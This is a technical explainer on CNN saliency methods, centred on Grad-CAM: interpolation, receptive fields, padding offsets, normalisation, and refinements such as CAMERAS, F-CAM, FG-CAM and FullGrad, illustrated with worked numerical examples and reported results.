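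Melander and colleagues also found more class information in groups of filters than in single filters. Without using class labels, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image's filter contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns. These patterns tracked the classes more closely than individual filters did. Removing the 2% of filters most prominent in the two patterns that best matched the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This result is evidence against the idea of one filter per class, but a filter could still represent a simpler feature, such as a texture, that several classes share.

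The best evidence that individual filters are meaningful comes from an experiment by Bau and colleagues. They replaced the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those filters, using a rotation that loses no information. A network that undoes the rotation in its next layer makes exactly the same predictions. If every direction in the space of activations were equally meaningful, the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original filters, but they matched 80% fewer. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual filters more than chance would explain. A filter may still respond to several things, which Bau and colleagues allow for, but they name each filter only for its best match.

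Another dispute concerns filters that respond to only one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* quotes a claim from earlier work that such filters may even harm a network's performance, so studying them "may be misleading". In its own experiments, however, removing a more selective filter tended to do more damage to accuracy on particular classes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* likewise treats the damage as proof that the object detectors it found are not spurious. But the damage doesn't show that a filter's label is accurate. If a filter labelled "snow" also responds to white sky, removing it will make the network worse at recognising ski resorts whether the network was relying on the snow or the sky.

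## Scaling the weighted map to the size of the image

The weighted sum of ResNet-50's last feature maps has 49 values, but the photograph has 50,176 pixels, so the map is enlarged by interpolation. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *CAMERAS* that this step generates 99.9% of the values in a finished Grad-CAM map. The result looks much more precise than the layer it was computed from, and several technical choices affect where the highlights fall and how large they appear.

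### Nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation

Enlargement works backwards. For each pixel of the large map, the software computes the matching position in the small map and reads off a value there. Let the small map have $n$ cells on each side and the large one $N$ pixels, both counted from 0. ONNX's *Resize*, part of the specification of a widely used file format for neural networks, lists several formulas for the position $u$ that matches pixel $x$. Two common ones are

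$$u = (x + 0.5)\,\frac{n}{N} - 0.5 \quad \text{(half-pixel centres)}$$

$$u = x\,\frac{n-1}{N-1} \quad \text{(aligned corners)}$$

With half-pixel centres, cells and pixels are treated as small squares, and the outer edges of the two grids line up. With aligned corners, the centres of the first and last cells line up with the centres of the first and last pixels.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation rounds $u$ to a whole number and copies that cell. With half-pixel centres, a 7×7 map then becomes 49 solid blocks of 32×32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which Selvaraju and colleagues use for Grad-CAM, mixes neighbouring cells instead. Along one row, with $i$ the whole part of $u$ and $t$ the remainder, the value is

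$$V(x) = (1 - t)\,M_i + t\,M_{i+1}$$

Doing the same along the columns makes each pixel a weighted mean of the four nearest cells. Where $u$ falls outside the grid, the interpolation uses the outermost cell's value.

Enlarging the row $[4, 1]$ to four values gives:

| Pixel | $u$, half-pixel centres | Value | $u$, aligned corners | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 3 |
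| 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbour interpolation gives 4, 4, 1, 1 under both conventions.

When a 7×7 map is scaled to 224×224 pixels, half-pixel centres place cell $c$, counting from 0, at pixel $15.5 + 32c$, and aligned corners place it at about $37.2c$. The two positions match at the centre of the image and differ by 15.5 pixels, about half a cell, at the edges. Aligned corners also give a corner cell only about a quarter of the total weight of an inner cell, which changes any score that sums the map over a region. ONNX uses half-pixel centres by default. Selvaraju and colleagues specify only that the interpolation is bilinear.

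### The values between the cells

The 3.25 and 1.75 in the example are weighted means of 4 and 1, and the network computed nothing at those positions. Suppose a finer layer would have given 8, 0, 2, 0, and each cell holds the mean of two adjacent numbers. The cells are still 4 and 1, so interpolation produces the same smooth slope. Any other fine pattern with these means would give the same slope, so the slope adds no evidence about where the important pixels lie inside a cell.

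Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted mean of nearby cells, so no pixel can exceed the largest cell value. The highest pixel always lies next to the centre of a cell, or in the flat strip along the border. In the pointing game, a 7×7 map therefore has only 49 possible answers, apart from ties. Cubic interpolation, which draws smoother curves through more cells, can create a peak higher than any cell. In one of ONNX's examples, it enlarges a grid of numbers from 1 to 16 into values from 0.47 to 16.53.

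Interpolation also spreads values across cell boundaries. In the blind network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the nine masked rows of cells cover 64% of the image's height, but HiResCAM's enlarged maps were blank over only 61%. The difference is eight rows of pixels, where bilinear interpolation spread values from the nearest unmasked row of cells.

### A cell and the pixels beneath it

Laying the enlarged map over the photograph assumes that each cell's value applies to the 32-pixel-wide block beneath it. In ResNet-50, however, a cell's theoretical receptive field is 483 pixels wide, about 15 times the width of that block. The assumption relies on pixels near the center of the field having more paths to the cell than pixels near the edge.

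*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions, which together have a 7×7 receptive field. Along one dimension, the number of paths from each of the seven pixels to the output cell is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. The central 3×3 pixels make up less than a fifth of the field but have about half of all the paths.

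With more layers, this distribution approaches the bell curve that Luo and colleagues found. For $n$ layers of stride 1 with filters $k$ pixels wide and equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

The theoretical width of the receptive field is $n(k-1) + 1$. For twenty layers of 3×3 filters, this is 41 pixels, but the standard deviation $\sigma$ is only 3.7. Because $\sigma$ grows with the square root of $n$, the influential part of the field becomes a smaller fraction of the whole as the network gets deeper. The proof makes simplifying assumptions, such as that weights and gradients are independent, but Luo and colleagues also measured nearly bell-shaped fields in networks with random weights and ReLUs.

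One can measure the effective field by starting a backward pass at a single cell and recording the gradient at each pixel. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* averages the activations of all filters at that cell, keeps the positive gradients and adds them up over many images. The result describes the network in general, so the pixels that mattered in one photograph may be distributed differently.

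Luo and colleagues did this for a ResNet that labels the parts of street scenes, in which each cell stands for a block 16 pixels wide. The theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 after, which is less than a tenth of the theoretical area but still about nine blocks wide. At the same proportion, ResNet-50's effective field would be about 140 pixels wide, or more than four cells, but this is a rough guess because the networks and tasks differ. A highlight over a dog's ear may therefore reflect the whole head, and a highlighted cell over the wall beside the dog may be responding to the dog.

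### Shifts from padding and stride

A cell's receptive field may also not be centred on its block. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives the centre for cell $c$ as

$$S c - P + \frac{r - 1}{2}$$

where $S$ is the combined stride of all layers, $P$ their combined padding and $r$ the width of the field. Padding is a border, usually of zeros, that a layer adds to its input so that the filter can also be placed at the edge.

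For VGG-16, with $S = 32$, $P = 90$ and $r = 212$, the receptive-field centres lie at $15.5 + 32c$, which is where half-pixel interpolation places the cells. For ResNet-50, with $P = 239$ and $r = 483$, they lie at $2 + 32c$, so half-pixel interpolation draws each cell 13.5 pixels too far right and 13.5 pixels too far down. This shift hardly matters for a dog that fills the picture, but it is nearly half the width of an object 30 pixels wide.

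The cause is a mismatch between stride and image size. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a filter moving two cells at a time across a map of even width uses the padding zeros on the left but never reaches those on the right. If the height is even, it likewise uses the zeros at the top but not those at the bottom. With a 224×224 image, this happens at all five downsampling layers of ResNet and MobileNet. A 225×225 image avoids the problem. The last grid then has 8×8 cells, and with equal padding on all sides, their receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 224, where interpolation with aligned corners would place them.

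The formula gives only the geometric centre. Alsallakh and colleagues found that training with uneven padding also made some filters lopsided, especially next to downsampling layers. The asymmetry could increase or reduce the shift. Retraining with 225×225 images made the filters more symmetric and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

Filters of even width can cause a larger displacement. *Convolution with even-sized kernels and symmetric padding* (2019) trained a ResNet with 2×2 filters and padding on one side only, and the activations gradually shifted towards the top left corner through the layers. A heatmap from such a network would be displaced in the same direction, even if it were enlarged accurately.

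Padding changes the strength of activations as well as their position. When Alsallakh and colleagues fed an all-zero image to a traffic light detector, its feature maps showed lines along the borders that grew thicker in deeper layers. In a street scene, the detector gave a score of only 7% to a clearly visible traffic light that lay in one of the affected bands. Moving the picture up or down restored a high score. A weighted sum of such feature maps can inherit the lines, and a reader may mistake them for evidence in the photograph.

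### ReLU before or after enlargement

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to the coarse map and then enlarge it. Jalwana and colleagues enlarge first. The order matters wherever a positive cell lies next to a negative one. With half-pixel centres, the row $[4, -4]$ becomes:

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| ReLU, then enlarge | 4, 3, 1, 0 |
| Enlarge, then ReLU | 4, 2, 0, 0 |

With bilinear interpolation, applying the ReLU before enlarging the map never gives a lower value than applying it afterwards, because it removes negative numbers before they can enter a weighted mean. If a 7×7 map is enlarged to 224×224 and two adjacent cells have equal and opposite values, the highlight between them extends 32 pixels from the centre of the positive cell when the ReLU comes first, and 16 when it comes last. Enlarging first lets the size of the negative value affect where the highlight ends, but that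 edge is still interpolated. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, the order makes no difference.

### Normalisation, thresholds and colours

Before display, software usually rescales the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{M - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

This removes the absolute size of the values. The rows $[4, 1]$, $[0.04, 0.01]$ and $[4, 3.9]$ all become $[1, 0]$. The second row might come from a class with hardly any support in the image, but its map looks as intense as the first row's. In the third row the two cells contribute almost equally, yet one appears in the strongest colour and the other as background. Dividing by the maximum alone would turn the third row into $[1, 0.975]$, which preserves the proportions but still hides the absolute size. A reader can compare regions within one normalised map, but not the strength of evidence between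 two images or two classes.

A threshold turns the map into a region with a sharp outline, and the region's size depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose one inner cell of a 7×7 map is positive and the rest are zero. After bilinear enlargement with half-pixel centres, a box around all pixels above 15% of the maximum, the threshold Selvaraju and colleagues use, is 54 pixels wide. For the same map, the box is 32 pixels wide at 50% and 14 at 80%.

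Real maps are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In *F-CAM*, Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) varied the threshold for CAM on photographs of birds and counted how often the resulting box matched the annotated one. CAM worked well only with thresholds close to zero, and its accuracy fell to zero as the threshold rose, because most values in the maps were very low. The best boxes therefore included areas where the heatmap showed no visible colour.

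Colours have no fixed meaning either. In the first figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks a high score for the class in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks evidence for the class in the panels made by covering parts of the image.

### Guided Grad-CAM: fine lines from a second picture

Several methods try to replace the smooth interpolated values with real detail. Guided Grad-CAM gets this detail from guided backpropagation, which uses the guided ReLU rule to carry the gradient of the class score back to the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation output. For the class "tiger cat", the product showed the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and left out the dog beside it.

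The fine lines come from the classifier's weights and activations, though through a modified backward pass. But they say little about the class, because guided backpropagation gives nearly identical pictures for different classes. Take a row of four pixels where guided backpropagation gives 2, 6, 6, 2 for both cat and dog. If the enlarged Grad-CAM maps are 4, 3.25, 1.75, 1 for the cat and 1, 1.75, 3.25, 4 for the dog, the products are

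$$\text{cat: } 8,\ 19.5,\ 10.5,\ 2 \qquad \text{dog: } 2,\ 10.5,\ 19.5,\ 8$$

The two explanations differ only because of the interpolated map. The stripes in the example are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise a tiger cat. They could appear in the picture for another class if its coarse map covered the same area. Guided Grad-CAM also fails tests that randomise the network's weights.

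### CAMERAS: more cells from an enlarged photograph

CAMERAS enlarges the photograph before the network processes it. At 1,000×1,000 pixels, the last grid of a ResNet has 32×32 cells instead of 7×7, so each cell covers only about 7 pixels of the original picture in each direction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000×1,000 pixels.
2. At each size, check that the predicted class is still the same, and skip the size if it isn't.
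3. Resize the feature maps and their gradients to 224×224 by bilinear interpolation, and average each over all accepted sizes.
4. Multiply the averaged gradients by the averaged activations at each pixel, add up the filters, and apply the ReLU and the normalisation.

Here the added detail comes from the classifier's own activations, without a second model or assumptions about what objects look like. But these activations come from separate runs of the network at different image sizes. When a photograph is enlarged to 1,000 pixels, ResNet-50's receptive field covers only 108 pixels of the original width, so each cell responds with less context. The network may recognise a dog by its outline at one size and by its fur at another, and the check in step 2 would not detect this because it compares only the predicted class. Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger feature maps must give more accurate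 results because they need less interpolation. This holds if all sizes sample the same underlying signal, but training a network at one size does not guarantee that they do.

They also want to use the variation of gradients within each feature map. When the chosen maps feed directly into global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position in a map, whatever the image size, so the extra detail comes entirely from the larger feature maps.

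In the pointing game, the benefit depended on the network:

| Share of hits (%) | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 90.4 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 57.3 | 69.9 |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| VGG-16, COCO | 54.2 | 55.4 |

Part of the gain for ResNet-50 may reflect the finer grid, which has more positions where the highest point can fall. A photograph that an Inception network labelled "chocolate sauce" gives better evidence that the detail comes from the classifier. CAMERAS highlighted the spoon rather than the sauce in the cup, and earlier methods that alter the image and observe the score had also highlighted the spoon.

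### F-CAM: a decoder trained to draw objects

F-CAM leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, a decoder, to produce a map at full resolution. The decoder receives the classifier's feature maps from early and late layers and labels each pixel as foreground or background. Nobody draws outlines for its training. Belharbi and colleagues instead derive the training signal from three sources:

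- **Coarse map.** They enlarge an ordinary CAM and treat its highest values as foreground and its lowest as background. Since many of these labels are wrong, each training step uses only one random pixel of each kind per image.
- **Colour and distance.** A penalty applies when nearby pixels of similar colour get different labels.
- **Size.** A further term pushes both the foreground and the background to be large, so that neither takes over the whole picture.

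The following scores are averages over three classifiers. The bird score counts boxes that overlap the annotated box by more than 50%. The score for OpenImages, a set of photographs with outlined objects, measures pixel-by-pixel agreement over all thresholds.

| Training signal | Birds (%) | OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (interpolated CAM) | 63.9 | 57.5 |
| Coarse map | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| Coarse map and size | 80.0 | 63.1 |
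| Coarse map and colour | 83.2 | 67.3 |
| All three | 86.5 | 70.6 |

For comparison, a blurred spot in the centre of every picture scores 59.7% on the birds, only slightly less than the interpolated CAM.

These are large improvements in localisation, but the classifier and its decisions are the same in every row. If the classifier recognised a bird by its beak alone, an accurate map would cover only the beak, but the colour and size terms would push the decoder to extend the region over the whole bird. The decoder uses the classifier's feature maps, but its foreground map doesn't affect the class score and isn't tied to a particular class. When the coarse map misses the object, the decoder learns from wrong labels and draws a sharp outline around the wrong thing.

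F-CAM is a tool for finding objects, and coarse activation maps are an obstacle to that. Belharbi and colleagues shrank the true outlines from OpenImages to the size of a typical activation map, then enlarged them again. Even these nearly perfect maps lost much of their agreement with the originals.

### FG-CAM: passing each cell's value down through the layers

Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, replace interpolation with a calculation that follows the network's own connections. Their method, FG-CAM, starts with the weighted feature maps of the last convolutional layer, before adding them up. It then distributes each value over the activations in the preceding layer that produced it, and repeats this until the grid is fine enough. If $I_j$ is the value of a cell and $x_i$ are the activations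 that feed into it through weights $w_{ij}$, activation $i$ receives

$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^+ x_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ x_{i'}}\, I_j$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At the chosen layer, the method adds up the filters and applies a ReLU. It can continue down to the pixels, with a slightly different rule for the last step because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing.

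Suppose a cell has the value 6 and three activations of 2, 1 and 1 feed into it with weights 1, 2 and −1. The positive products are 2 and 2, so the first two activations receive 3 each, the third receives nothing, and the total is still 6. Unlike interpolation, the rule can separate two pixels in the same block if the network treated them differently.

The added detail therefore comes from the classifier's weights and its activations on the original image. It is not an exact account of the score, because the rule treats the third activation as having no effect, although it reduced the cell's response. Errors in the starting values also remain. If Grad-CAM's averaged gradient gives a positive value to a cell that does not affect the later layers' output, FG-CAM passes that value down, and the error appears in finer detail.

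Qiu and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the highest-ranked half of the pixels in each map, blurred the rest of the photograph, and measured how much the network's confidence fell on average. The version of FG-CAM in this test starts from Grad-CAM's filter weights.

| Grid | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14×14 | 44.53% | 24.25% | 18.69% |
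| 28×28 | 72.89% | 27.32% | 19.55% |
| 56×56 | 83.80% | 30.76% | 19.65% |

FG-CAM kept almost the same score as the grid became finer. At full image resolution its drop was 16.81%, compared with 25.48% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses the same rules but starts from the class score. However, the comparison applies Grad-CAM directly to earlier layers, where one weight per filter works badly. It doesn't include the usual Grad-CAM map, taken from the last layer and enlarged by interpolation, so it doesn't show how much the refinement improves on that map.

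A noise-reducing variant keeps only the strongest 10% of the patterns in the starting values. On the 14×14 grid, it raised the share of the map inside the annotated box from 51% to 67%. But it was no better at showing what affected the prediction, since a combined score from adding and removing pixels in order of importance (higher is better) fell slightly from 0.506 to 0.491.

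## What the maps show at different depths of the network

A gradient-weighted map can be computed at any convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, the map has 3,136 cells at the first resolution level and 49 at the last, and the two heatmaps for one photograph and class can look very different. But in most ReLU networks, gradient times activation accounts for the same score at every layer, apart from constants added in later layers. The two maps are therefore two breakdowns of the same score, rather than separate contributions to it, such as textures in one and object parts in the other.

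### The same score at every layer

Take a network of convolutions, dense layers, ReLUs and max pooling, and fix one image. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and each pooling window copies one of its inputs. As long as these choices stay the same, everything after layer $l$ amounts to a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant. The weights are the gradients. The constant comes from the biases, the fixed numbers that later layers add to their sums, and each bias reaches the score multiplied by its own gradient:

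$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} G^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + \sum_{m > l} \sum_n b^{(m)}_n \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial b^{(m)}_n}$$

The first sum covers the filters and cells of layer $l$, and the second covers the biases $b^{(m)}_n$ of every later layer $m$. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) gives one such equation for each layer. The first sum is also the total of the HiResCAM map before its ReLU.

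Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the equation for the input image in a different way. In a network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the score, and any function that scales in this way equals its gradient times its input. To include the biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treat them as the weights of extra inputs that always equal 1.

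For example, suppose a layer has one filter with activations $[2, 1]$. The next layer has one filter with weights −1, 1 and 1, a bias of 2, and zero padding. The left cell of its output is $2 + 1 + 2 = 5$ and the right cell is $-2 + 1 + 2 = 1$, and the ReLU changes neither. A dense layer with weights 1 and 2 then gives a score of $1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 1 = 7$.

The gradients at the second layer are 1 and 2. Raising the first layer's left cell by 1 adds 1 to the score through the second layer's left cell and subtracts 2 through the second layer's right cell, so the gradient of the first layer's left cell is $1 - 2 = -1$. The gradient of the first layer's right cell is $1 + 2 = 3$.

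| Layer | Left cell | Right cell | Later biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| First | −2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The left cell has the highest value in the second layer's map and a negative value in the first layer's map, and both values are correct. Setting the left cell to zero lowers the score from 7 to 2 in the second layer but raises it from 7 to 9 in the first. The second layer's left cell also depends on the first layer's right cell and on the bias, so the two left cells represent different things despite their matching positions.

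Adding the two maps gives $[3, 5]$, which sums to 8. This total is meaningless because the evidence in the second map is already in the first. "The evidence at layer $l$" therefore means the whole score, minus the biases of later layers, written in terms of that layer's activations.

Grad-CAM's maps don't satisfy the equation when gradients vary over a feature map. The mean gradient at the first layer is 1, so Grad-CAM gives $[2, 1]$, with the highest value on the cell that lowered the score.

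### Where the equation fails

The equation applies only to a layer that every path from the image to the score passes through. The output of a ResNet block meets this condition, but a layer inside the block does not, because the shortcut carries part of the signal around it.

The equation also requires activation functions that are straight lines through zero on each side, like ReLU. Swish, which EfficientNet uses, is curved. For an input of 1, it outputs 0.73 with a slope of 0.93, so slope times input exceeds the output by 0.20. Srinivas and Fleuret call such a difference an implicit bias and add it to the sum, which makes the equation hold for any activation function. But this term changes with the input, so it is no longer a constant of the network.

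The equation also fails when layers multiply activations by one another, as EfficientNet's do, because doubling both factors quadruples the product. It also fails when the target is the softmax probability.

### FullGrad: putting the biases on the map

The biases can make up most of the total. In the example, they supply 6 of the 7 points at the first layer. Srinivas and Fleuret propose FullGrad to include them. It starts from the gradient times the pixel values and adds each bias times its gradient. A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every cell, but the gradient differs from cell to cell, so each filter has its own bias map.

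In the example, the second layer's bias map is $[2, 4]$. Adding it to the first layer's map gives $[0, 7]$, whose entries sum to 7. This addition is valid, unlike adding the activation maps of two layers, because each bias enters the calculation only once.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that an ordinary heatmap, with one value for each of $D$ inputs, has too few values to describe a linear function, which has $D$ weights and a constant. They prove that no such heatmap can, in general, both account for the full score and stay the same wherever the network behaves as one linear function.

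An exact decomposition of the score can still reveal little about the image. In the earlier saturation example, $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$ with $a = b = 1$, both cells have zero gradients, so the decomposition assigns the whole score to the constant 1, which has no location in the image.

The finished FullGrad map is no longer exact. If $x$ is the image, $G^x$ its gradient and $B^{l,k}$ the bias map of filter $k$ in layer $l$, the map is

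$$S = \psi(G^x \odot x) + \sum_l \sum_k \psi(B^{l,k})$$

where $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In the example, both $[-2, 3]$ and $[2, 4]$ become $[0, 1]$, and their sum is $[0, 2]$. The signs have gone, and a filter with tiny contributions counts as much as one with large contributions. Biases in dense layers have no position, so FullGrad leaves them out. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the map as approximate for these reasons.

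Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad on ImageNet by blacking out the pixels that each method ranked lowest. Removing the pixels FullGrad chose changed VGG-16's output less than removing those chosen by Grad-CAM or by three methods based on pixel gradients. FullGrad's maps were poor guides to which pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a task that depends on the sign of the evidence. Maps that the researchers only enlarged, without taking absolute values or rescaling their values, worked much better on this task.

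Grabska-Barwińska doubts that the biases explain FullGrad's success. For each layer of VGG-16, the experiment compared a map of gradient times activation with a map of gradient times bias. It tested each map by removing pixels, starting with the least important, until the predicted class changed, and then compared the amount removed with the amount for a map from another image. The activation maps did better than the bias maps at every layer. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that FullGrad succeeds because it combines many layers, whether or not the parts add up to the score.

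### Layer totals in trained networks

Grabska-Barwińska also summed gradient times activation over each layer for a photograph of a gazelle. The original ResNet-50 gave the class a score of 18.3, but the totals differed widely between layers, and many were negative. Biases accounted for the difference between each total and the score. Most of these biases come from batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature map by constants fixed after training. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise found that these constants often outweigh the ordinary biases.

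In a version of ResNet-50 without biases, every layer had the same total, 20.2, which equaled the class score. Grabska-Barwińska made this version by shrinking the biases to zero in small steps while retraining the other weights, and it kept more than 99% of the original network's performance.

A layer's total can be negative even when the layer holds no evidence against the class. Suppose a network has to pass on the number 3 as evidence for the class. It can store $\text{ReLU}(10 - 3) = 7$ in one layer and compute $10 - 7 = 3$ in the next. Gradient times activation at the first of these layers is −7, and the bias in the next layer supplies 10. The total is negative because the first layer represents supporting evidence as a low activation. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that this mechanism explains the large negative regions in ResNet-50's maps. Those regions disappeared in the version without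 biases, whose maps also matched the gazelle's position better at all layers.

Zero activation is thus a poor baseline for such a filter, because it doesn't mean that the filter's pattern is absent. Still, removing the biases did not improve the best maps Grabska-Barwińska could obtain from ResNet-50. Those came from the top layers, where the maps with and without biases were very similar.

### Why averaging does more damage in shallow layers

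Grad-CAM has an additional problem in shallow layers. An early filter for fur may respond equally to a dog on the left and a cat on the right, with activations $[5, 5]$. The later layers can still treat the two places differently, since they also receive the responses of other filters around each place. Suppose the gradients are $[1.5, -0.5]$ for "dog" and $[-0.5, 1.5]$ for "cat":

| Class | Gradient times activation | Mean gradient | Grad-CAM |
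|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | [7.5, −2.5] | 0.5 | [2.5, 2.5] |
| Cat | [−2.5, 7.5] | 0.5 | [2.5, 2.5] |

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) attributes Grad-CAM's failure at earlier layers to its averaging of the gradients. The gradients separate the two animals, but their averages are the same for both classes, so Grad-CAM produces identical maps. Because every cell gets the same filter weights, whatever part of the picture it responds to, the finished map can separate the animals only if the feature maps do.

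In a deep layer, one filter may respond to dogs' faces and another to cats' faces, so the activations provide the distinction that averaging the gradient removes. A shallow Grad-CAM map could also separate two objects if their colours or textures activated different filters, so whether it fails depends on the picture as well as the layer.

In *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (2022), Cheng, Jiang and colleagues measured how well gradient-based scores predict a filter's effect in VGG-16. They replaced one feature map at a time with its average activation and recorded the drop in a class score or in a unit of the next stage. Gradient times activation, averaged over the map's cells, had a correlation of 0.985 with the drop for the last stage and the class score on ImageNet, and 0.895 between the first two stages. The mean gradient alone, which is Grad-CAM's filter weight, had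 correlations of 0.42 to 0.62. That weight ignores how strongly the filter responded, so averaging alone does not explain the gap.

### Grad-CAM from the first layer to the last

When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successive layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps for "tiger cat" located the animal less accurately the shallower the layer. They attribute this to shallow filters having small receptive fields and responding to local patterns that matter mainly to the next layer. Ćiprijanović, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *DeepMerge*, saw the same trend in a small network that detects merging galaxies. The maps improved from the first to the last of its three convolutional layers, though the comparison shows only one galaxy image.

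In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps changed little between most adjacent layers and more where the grid size changed. Grad-CAM located both a cat and a dog at the last resolution level, but failed at earlier levels. They reported similar trends for ResNets with 18 and 50 layers.

The shortcuts probably explain this pattern. Within a level, each block adds a correction to the feature maps it receives, so most of their content carries over. The shortcuts also carry gradients back with little change. Global average pooling follows the last level, so the gradients there start out equal at every cell, and averaging them does little harm. The grid, the number of filters and the shortcut all change between levels, so the pictures can't show that grid size alone causes the jump.

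Rebuffi and colleagues measured the decline with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, counting a hit if the map's highest point fell on the object or within 15 pixels of it. They separately scored "difficult" images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another kind of object is present. The table gives each method's result at its best level in ResNet-50.

| Method | Best of four levels | All images (%) | Difficult images (%) |
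|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fourth | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| Gradient times activation | Fourth | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| NormGrad | Third | 84.6 | 72.2 |
| Largest gradient | Second | 83.9 | 70.3 |
| Always the image centre | – | 69.6 | 42.4 |

At most other layers, Grad-CAM did worse than pointing at the centre of the image. NormGrad, which Rebuffi and colleagues introduced, multiplies the length of the gradient vector at each cell by the length of the activation vector there. It performed best one level before the last, while taking the largest absolute gradient at each cell worked best two levels before the last. The deepest layer is therefore the best choice for only some methods.

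### Which layers distinguish classes

To find out where features become specific to classes, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose with depth in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A second measure, how much the average of each feature map differs between images, also rose, except in the last two layers of VGG-16. They trust accuracy more because the second measure also depends on the general size of a layer's activations.

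A shallow layer's activations must contain information about the class even when a linear classifier applied to them has low accuracy, because the network computes its prediction from those same activations. The linear classifier may fail to extract this information because it only weights and adds activations, whereas the later layers also apply ReLUs between their sums.

Rebuffi and colleagues also correlated VGG-16's map for the most likely class with its map for the least likely class for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation gave correlations close to 1 at all layers, so its maps barely depend on the class. Grad-CAM and gradient times activation gave negative correlations.

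Rebuffi and colleagues consider a correlation of zero ideal, because the least likely class is absent from the image and its map should be uninformative. This standard is questionable for signed maps. If a dog's face raises the score for a dog breed and lowers the score for "black widow", correct maps for the two classes have opposite signs there. Rebuffi and colleagues themselves attribute the negative correlations to opposed relationships that the network has learned.

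A proposed remedy, meta-saliency, takes one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map. This brought the correlations closer to zero for nearly all methods. However, the resulting map describes a slightly altered version of the network that made the prediction.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually attributes the output to the last convolutional layer, whereas most gradient methods attribute it to the input pixels. Comparing their maps directly therefore confuses the effect of the method with the effect of depth. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out that Grad-CAM's task is easier because it explains only the end of the network. They applied eleven methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18, treating the layers before the two deeper positions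 as fixed preprocessing.

Their test pictures are 2×2 grids of ImageNet photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence on its own. The localisation score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the photograph of the chosen class, so a uniform map scores 25%. They computed 2,000 maps per method in each of three settings:

- **GridPG.** The network processes the whole grid, and the four photographs show different classes. Any photograph can influence any class score.
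- **DiFull.** Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The other three can't influence its score, so any value on them is an error.
- **DiPart.** Each photograph has its own classifier, but the convolutions run over the whole grid. Neighbouring photographs can influence a score only where receptive fields cross the border.

In DiFull and DiPart, the top left and bottom right photographs show the same class. A method that marks everything typical of the class will highlight both, although the bottom right one has no influence in DiFull.

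On GridPG, the gradient-based methods did badly at the input, where positive values were almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. They improved with depth, and at the final layer integrated gradients and gradient times activation localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from being applied at the final layer.

Part of this agreement is mathematically guaranteed, because gradient times activation and Grad-CAM give the same result before the ReLU at the final layer of a ResNet. The finding is more informative for methods and layers without such a guarantee.

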